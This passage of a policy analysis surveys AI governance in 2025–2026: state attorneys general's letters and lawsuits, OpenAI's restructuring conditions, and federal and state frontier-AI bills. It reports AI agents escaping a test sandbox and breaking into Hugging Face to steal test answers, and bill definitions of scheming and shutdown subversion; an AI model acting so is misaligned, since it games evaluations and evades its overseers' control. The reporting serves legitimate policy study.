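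Anthropic also stood to gain. It was in a legal dispute with the Trump administration over its refusal to give the military unrestricted access to its AI, and a pope who opposed autonomous weapons was a useful ally. Olah may still have been sincere, but a company gives up little by welcoming critics unless it also agrees to do what they ask, and his reported remarks contain no such promise.

### Effects on legislators and companies

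No good evidence shows that any of these texts led a legislator or an AI company to act differently. The most likely case is Anthropic's refusal to give the military unrestricted access, but the company was already in court over that refusal when Leo published the encyclical. *Antiqua et Nova* had condemned autonomous weapons earlier, but no evidence connects it to Anthropic's decision.

The clearest result of the encyclical was the Rome Declaration, which came out of a three-day meeting on AI and nuclear war that the Vatican hosted at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes the meeting as explicitly "an outworking" of the encyclical. The participants included 30 Nobel laureates, 30 former heads of state and government, and representatives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026). Adibuah's *Echoing Pope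 Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* reports that more than 200 people signed the declaration, which called for responsible AI development and the complete elimination of nuclear weapons.

Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (2026) points out that the Vatican has no power to write safety standards or make companies disclose how their systems work. The Vatican's influence runs through Catholic schools, universities, hospitals and charities, and is likely to be slow and hard to trace. *Rerum Novarum* gave moral support to a labour movement that could organise strikes and win votes. If *Magnifica Humanitas* has a similar effect, it will probably be through unions and Catholic voters who care about jobs. Leaving superintelligence out of their demands would be consistent with the pope's own priorities.

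## State attorneys general

State attorneys general can demand AI companies' internal records and take the companies to court, often without any new AI law. *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'* (Clough, 2025) reported in January that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had reminded businesses that various existing laws already applied to AI.

### Powers and procedure

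Attorneys general's broadest legal tool is consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe while hiding what it knows about the dangers may be breaking the law, even if the statute doesn't mention AI. Under product-liability law, a company must not sell a defective product and must warn customers of its risks, though companies can dispute whether a chatbot's conversation is a product. Attorneys general also supervise charities, which matters because a nonprofit controls OpenAI. In some states they can also enforce new laws on frontier AI developers.

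A state attorney general's case often begins with a letter to the company. The letter is not legally binding, but it makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know about the problem. The next step is usually a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents. The Innovation Attorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that when many states investigate together, one attorney general coordinates the work and serves a single subpoena for all of them.

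Attorneys general may then sue a company and reach a settlement. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta over social media's effects on young people. Almost three years later, Meta accepted an $18 billion settlement and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The settlement bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

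### Letters about children and delusions

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about chatbots that flirted with children, after Reuters reported on the Meta documents that Hawley later cited. The same month, Ken Paxton of Texas began investigating Meta and Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. He suspected them of deceptively marketing chatbots as mental-health tools.

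Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI in September, after parents blamed the company for their teenage son's suicide. The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reports that the two officials had also met OpenAI's lawyers. The company had more reason than most to listen, because both officials were reviewing its plan to restructure. By 23 September Bonta had spoken to Sam Altman and was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

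The largest warning to the companies about how chatbots treat adults as well as children was a letter dated 9 December. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) said attorneys general from 40 states signed it, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists all 42 signatories, who came from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Bonta and Paxton did not sign.

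The letter went to 13 companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity AI and five companion-chatbot companies (Character Technologies, Replika, Luka, Chai AI and Nomi AI). It concerned "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users to win their approval or encourage false beliefs. The signatories cited six deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. They wanted safety testing, clear warnings to consumers and procedures for recalling dangerous chatbots. They also asked the companies to meet Pennsylvania and New Jersey officials and commit to changes by 16 January 2026.

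The attorneys general argued that such flattery could be a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, and that the companies also had duties to warn customers and to avoid marketing defective products. The letter raised the possibility of criminal as well as civil liability, according to Inside Investigator, which described it as a response to Trump's order against state AI laws. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* dates the letter two days before Trump signed the order, and the 42 signatures would have taken time to collect.

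All of these letters and investigations were about present harms. The attorneys general treated sycophancy as a defect in a consumer product. Safety researchers also study it, because it is a small example of training that produces behaviour the developer did not want. The attorneys general asked for testing and recall procedures to address present harms, though these could also help against catastrophic misuse.

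### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business, and Attorney General Jennings opened a review that October. Under Delaware law, she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

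After she and Bonta intervened, OpenAI instead proposed that the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In late October 2025, both officials conditionally agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the fullest version of the conditions.

| Subject | What OpenAI must do | What stays open |
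|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | Require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, on "safety and security issues" | Which decisions count as safety and security issues |
| Safety and Security Committee | Keep it under the nonprofit, with an effective right to approve the company's safety-related actions and the power to halt a release | Whether the committee uses its power |
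| Control | Let the nonprofit's board appoint and remove the company's directors | The nonprofit can choose to give up the shares that carry this right |
| Separate directors | Keep the committee's chair off the company's board, and within a year have one more director who serves only the nonprofit | Every other director may sit on both boards |
| Young users | Continue to reduce risks to "teens and others" | What measures to take |
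| Outside scrutiny | Publish a yearly progress report, make senior staff available to California's attorney general every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission | Whether the attorney general could block such a change |

The rule on safety decisions is the most important. It prevents OpenAI's directors from defending a risky release by pointing to a duty to shareholders, as directors of an ordinary company can. But the rule does not define how safe a model has to be. The committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, but it does not have to. The memorandum requires no particular test, specifies no fine, and sends disputes to a San Francisco court. SB 1047 would have barred OpenAI from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas the memorandum leaves that judgement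 to members of OpenAI's own nonprofit board.

Some of the conditions also kept existing arrangements in place. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, and the memorandum describes its approval right as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general gained an agreement that OpenAI cannot end on its own, along with notice of any material change to the committee's powers.

The memorandum bears more directly on catastrophic risk than anything else the attorneys general did about AI companies in 2025. It covers the safety of artificial general intelligence, though it never mentions catastrophe or loss of control. Its "risk thresholds" are presumably OpenAI's own limits for dangerous abilities such as biological research and hacking.

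It is weaker evidence that the two attorneys general had come to fear a catastrophe. Charity law required Jennings to defend the mission that OpenAI's founders had written ten years earlier, whatever she thought of it. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company from the start, neither official could have used this power to obtain the conditions.

Critics doubted that the conditions would matter. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked how the nonprofit would stay independent. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, was more positive. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) described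 the outcome as a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

The coalition checked OpenAI's compliance ten months later. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. That counts against Weissman's view, because delays cost a company money in a competitive market. But the committee consists of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public evidence that it had its own staff. OpenAI had until late October to name the second separate director and had not yet done so. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on safety decisions because of a hacking incident that July.

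### The lawsuits of 2026

The 13 companies' response to the December letter did not satisfy the attorneys general. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character.AI as the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 1 June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued both OpenAI and Altman personally. He accused them of deceptive practices, negligence and selling a defective product, and sought civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Florida prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading a university gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led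 Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

Eleven days after Florida sued, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The investigators wanted to know how ChatGPT affected children, teenagers and older people, and how OpenAI handled their data, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI said it was cooperating. In August it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, but the children's group Common Sense Media later said some of them did not work as intended.

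Until July, the states' cases against AI companies concerned the same harms as their letters. That month OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it. OpenAI lost control in a limited sense, since it failed to notice the agents rather than trying and failing to stop them.

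On 3 August, 15 attorneys general wrote to Altman about the attack. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests that prompted models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits. Six of these eight states' attorneys general had signed the letter.

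Most of the allegations in the eight lawsuits were familiar. The states said ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people to kill themselves. But they also accused OpenAI of creating rogue agents, and Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of the states wanted to restrict work on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values. That would limit OpenAI far more than the 2025 conditions do, but it is only a request, and a judge may doubt that a law against misleading consumers covers research.

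Seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They were suing a leading American AI company while Trump was trying to limit state regulation, but the suits were fairly safe politically because they used old consumer laws and focused on children. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

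The two attorneys general who had approved OpenAI's restructuring also investigated the company. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Jennings's department had subpoenaed the company. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reported that Bonta had opened an investigation in September and issued his own subpoena around the start of October. Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

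Bonta's case is the clearest example of an attorney general acting on loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and quotes current and former employees who feared "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accused OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of the incidents. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) quotes Pusateri's reply that Bonta appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". If that is true, it is a reason to investigate the other companies too.

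Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and argued that the attack was a foreseeable result of careless testing. He compared AI to cars and toys, which companies are not allowed to test in ways that can hurt people. This comparison makes loss of control an ordinary product safety issue, which helps a lawyer who needs to hold a company responsible. It also means an attorney general can act on the risk without believing that AI might end humanity.

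The eight-state suits and Bonta's suit came after the Hugging Face attack, so they are weak evidence of what attorneys general feared in 2025. The restructuring conditions came before the attack, but Bonta sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than under the conditions. The strongest measure in the conditions is halting a model's release, which would not have stopped agents that escaped during testing.

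## Bipartisan bills on advanced AI in Congress

On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had attacked the "tech barons" earlier that month, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill covered loss of control almost ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state attorneys general took up the issue only after that break-in.

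The two senators had already published an outline in September 2023 for a law under which a new federal body would license advanced models. S. 2938 would require less than that. The bill therefore suggests that one Republican and one Democrat remained worried after the turn toward competition, but it is poor evidence that anyone became newly worried in 2025.

### What S. 2938 would require

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same threshold but added a condition about cost. Training compute is an imperfect guide to danger. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

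The Energy Department would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. Much of the testing would be classified, and the department is used to secret technical work because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

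The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities or trying to subvert a shutdown
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn the system into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets

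The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The definition includes what safety researchers fear, a system that resists shutdown or pursues goals its designers did not intend. But it also includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which on a literal reading would cover a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when the user asked for one. The behaviour counts even if operators can stop or correct it. This breadth matters less than it might, because an incident carries no penalty in itself and the department uses the definition only to know what to look for.

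Hawley and Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence by three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, it can match or exceed humans across most domains, and it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Most writers on superintelligence set a higher bar than matching humans. The third characteristic makes danger part of the definition, so a highly capable system would not qualify if it could not plausibly escape human control.

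Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, including options for licensing models and monitoring the hardware that runs them. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A separate clause would require the programme, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise, to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill would not let the government take over a company, and it does not require the 360-day plan to cover nationalization, although the Secretary could presumably include it.

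Hawley's public case for the bill was more conventional than its text. His statement quoted in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* cited national security, civil liberties and labour protections, but did not mention superintelligence. Speeches and press releases can understate what a politician is willing to put into law.

### Taking part and passing

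The bill requires a developer, before releasing a covered model, to participate in the programme and hand over whatever materials the Secretary requests. These may include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves). A developer that fails to meet either requirement, or releases a model anyway, would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Nextgov reported that the bill would prohibit a model's release until it "meets the bill's required safety criteria" and fine a developer for each day a model operated without "government clearance", but the text contains no safety criteria and no clearance requirement.

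Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, would require developers to participate in the department's testing and disclose information, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. A developer could release a model immediately after the department reported that it regularly deceives its operators. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

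In practice, the difference might be smaller. The bill does not define participation or set a deadline for finishing the tests, so a determined Secretary could delay a release by arguing that a company has not participated until testing is complete. A company would also find it awkward to sell a model that federal testers had called dangerous. But the bill sends the reports to developers and the yearly analysis to Congress, and does not say that the public would see either.

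*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), correctly described the bill's requirement as disclosure before deployment. MIRI wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, and the analyst was enthusiastic about the bill. The analyst especially liked that nationalization was "on the table", because this suggested that the senators took superintelligence seriously.

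The analyst also found two gaps. The bill does not address superintelligence built in other countries, and it does not require disclosure before a company begins training a model or uses one internally. The second criticism is slightly overstated. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a large training run, and the Secretary can request information from any developer, so the department could perhaps request it before training begins. But the ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal test, so the ban would not have applied to them.

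The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who had tried that summer to stop states from regulating AI. Nearly a year later, the bill's sponsors were still asking for a vote.

### Other proposals from 2025

The other proposals differed a good deal in how closely they dealt with catastrophic risk.

| Target | Proposal | Main sponsors | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
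| Secrecy inside AI companies | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 | Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (R), Coons, Klobuchar and Schatz (D); in the House, Obernolte (R) and Lieu (D) | Not enacted |
| Help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney and Jerry Moran (R), Reed and Hassan (D), King (independent) | The version of December 2024 lapsed in January 2025 |
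| Liability for harm | AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Durbin (D) and Hawley (R) | Not enacted |
| Chatbots for minors | GUARD Act, October 2025 | Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Not enacted |
| Military planning for artificial general intelligence | A provision of the annual defence bill | Part of a bill that both parties supported | Became law in December |

The whistleblower bill would have barred companies from retaliating against employees who reported security flaws or serious dangers to the public. Employees are often the only people who know what an unreleased model can do, so the bill could have helped with catastrophic risk as well as ordinary misconduct, even though it would not have restricted models.

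Despite its name, the bill on American dominance focused most narrowly on catastrophe. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department, as the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* shows. Its sponsors first introduced it before Trump returned to office, and its lead sponsor, Mitt Romney, retired weeks later.

The AI LEAD Act would have classified AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a defective design or a missing warning. AI companies can still dispute in court whether their systems are products, and the bill would have settled that question in the plaintiffs' favour. The GUARD Act would have banned companies from offering AI companions to minors and required them to check users' ages. Both bills responded mainly to harm that parents had already described to Congress, and the GUARD Act would not have addressed loss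 of control over AI.

Hawley sponsored or cosponsored S. 2938 and three of the four other bills in the table, so a count of bills would overstate how many Republicans wanted rules for AI. He also took little political risk by introducing them, since opposition to Silicon Valley was already part of his political identity.

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), updated in December, lists one enacted AI law, the Take It Down Act on non-consensual deepfakes. Congress also passed the defence bill that month, with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. One provision requires the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study the path toward artificial general intelligence and its risks. This was the only proposal on very advanced AI to become law in 2025, and it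 imposed no duties on AI companies. In the ordinary legislative process, bills on children's safety got further than bills on catastrophic risk. A House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harm to children, some of which covered chatbots.

Members of the House select committee on China also raised the loss of control of AI in June, at a hearing on why American AI must lead. The witnesses included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether a country might lose control of it. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was preparing a bill to require that artificial general intelligence be aligned with human values. Asking a question at a hearing doesn't commit a member to anything, but the hearing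 showed that the same politicians could worry about both competition with China and losing control of AI.

### The Great American AI Act and FRONTIER

The next serious attempt came from the House, where Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the whistleblower bill, released a draft bill on 4 June 2026 that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call reported that the draft, called the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long, was backed by three members from each party, and appeared days after Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft includes whistleblower protections from an earlier bipartisan bill.

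The draft predates the Hugging Face attack, so a more likely influence is Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) wrote that a "remarkable shift" in AI policy began with that announcement, most visibly among Trump's officials. Bullock, who had earlier criticised the drafting of the moratorium, thought the Great American AI Act contained the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but considered the Act harmful overall as written because it would displace so many state laws.

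On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They kept the draft's sections on the Commerce Department, reduced the preemption and revised the auditing rules. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anton Leicht, who had been gloomy about safety policy in 2025, thought the bill was "actually worth going for". A sponsor's press office chooses which praise to print, but several of the people it quoted had criticised the June draft.

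FRONTIER's duties increase with a developer's size, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and notify a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, of any critical safety incident. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the Under Secretary licenses.

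The assessor would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million a day. This emergency power would have covered a model that escaped during testing, if the Secretary had known about the danger in time. S. 2938 has no similar power.

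The bill defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly than Hawley and Blumenthal defined loss of control. There must be a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Smaller episodes would still have to be reported if they were critical safety incidents, which include loss of control, whatever harm it causes, and some deception that a model uses to undermine its developer's monitoring.

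The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a worrying definition of acceptable catastrophic risk, under which a developer has done enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Regulators routinely weigh risks against benefits, but a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use this test to defend a considerable chance of disaster, and assessors would have to challenge its estimate. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less compute would stay outside the law until Congress acted.

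### September 2026

Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly in September that their companies' products posed existential risks. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that within a week, members of both parties were promoting new and existing proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" and writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley was now making an argument about loss of control that, a year earlier, had appeared in the bill's text but not in his own remarks.

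Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had sponsored the whistleblower bill, was promoting a bill he had introduced in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill for a kill switch controlled by companies by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

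The coalition outside Congress had also changed. On 16 September a group of organisations wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed. The signatories included Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which had mostly campaigned about children, families and jobs. They treated frontier safety as the minimum and listed extra rules for children's chatbots among other measures that deserved attention. This is some of the best evidence that people who joined the fight over present harms could later support measures against catastrophe. But the letter followed a summer of incidents, so it does not show that they held the same view in 2025.

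Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but House leaders had brought none of them to the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election and warned against smothering innovation.

### The three bills of December

After the midterms, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and then a discussion draft in early December. Senator Adam Schiff (D-California) introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had meanwhile revised FRONTIER. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills.

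| Bill | Who would test models | When the government could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, 2025 | Energy Department | When the developer refused to participate or disclose | No preemption clause |
| FRONTIER, July 2026 | Private assessors with a federal licence | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
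| FRONTIER, revised | Private assessors | When a model is dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger laws alone |
| MONITOR | Private assessors | Whenever it withholds approval, which every advanced model needs before release | Leaves stronger laws alone |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | When the Commerce Secretary finds the danger unacceptable; models must also meet federal standards | Leaves stronger laws alone |

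MONITOR would establish the kind of licensing that Nextgov had mistakenly seen in S. 2938. Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Schiff had favoured independent monitors inside AI companies since at least September, when he also wrote, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that he had been hearing about an existential threat "for years". He was worried before he proposed his bill, so politicians can hold such beliefs for some time before they legislate on them.

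SAFE AI goes furthest. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justified the bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments". Maloy was milder, stressing clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

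Some of S. 2938 reappeared in these later bills. As introduced in July, FRONTIER used the same compute threshold and also made loss of control and deception by a model matters for federal attention. It kept the $1 million daily fine, but as the maximum for most violations, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal had made it the minimum. SAFE AI brought back government testing. The Energy Department programme did not return, since all three December bills would put the regulator in Commerce, where Romney and his colleagues had wanted their office in 2024. That may simply be because CAISI was already there. FRONTIER also dropped labour markets and civil liberties from the definition of the risk, and did not define superintelligence.

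Other bills took up only some of the ideas in the smaller bills of 2025. SAFE AI's liability rules have the same aim as the AI LEAD Act but focus on a model's unintended actions. The summary of the July bill does not include the whistleblower protections in the June draft. FRONTIER left laws protecting minors to the states, so the GUARD Act's subject stayed separate from frontier safety.

The three December bills kept more of the earlier bills' provisions than of their sponsors. Hawley and Blumenthal led none of the three. Obernolte, who had introduced FRONTIER with two other Republicans and three Democrats, was not a sponsor of the revised version, although Trahan said they were still talking. Maloy was the only Republican to sponsor any of the three. The bills lost Republican sponsors as they became stricter and stopped overriding state laws. They will still need Republican support to pass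 the Senate and get past a Republican president.

The bills introduced in this Congress lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic leadership. If Congress passed SAFE AI that month, the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other rules would not take effect until mid-2028.

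## State laws for frontier AI developers

Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk by December 2026, but three states had. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Unlike the letters and stalled bills of 2025, these laws bind companies, but they require much less than SB 1047 would have. They mainly require plans, reports and, in Illinois, audits.

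### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York uses the same two thresholds in *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment that replaced the original text of the RAISE Act.

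Both states define catastrophic risk in almost the same terms as the later FRONTIER Act, with the same minimum of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Murder, assault, extortion and theft are the crimes that count if a model commits them without meaningful human oversight. The clause on models that evade human control puts loss of control into the operative text of a law, which SB 1047 only came close to doing. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful military use of a model.

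A large developer in California must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change within 30 days and justify it.

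When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Misleading statements about these risks are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

New York's requirements are almost the same as California's, but large developers must also file a statement every two years that identifies their main owners, and pay fees to support a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois copied much of California's law and added a yearly audit by an independent third party, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that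 the framework and audit requirements take effect a year after the rest of the law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | For some employees | None | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
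| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

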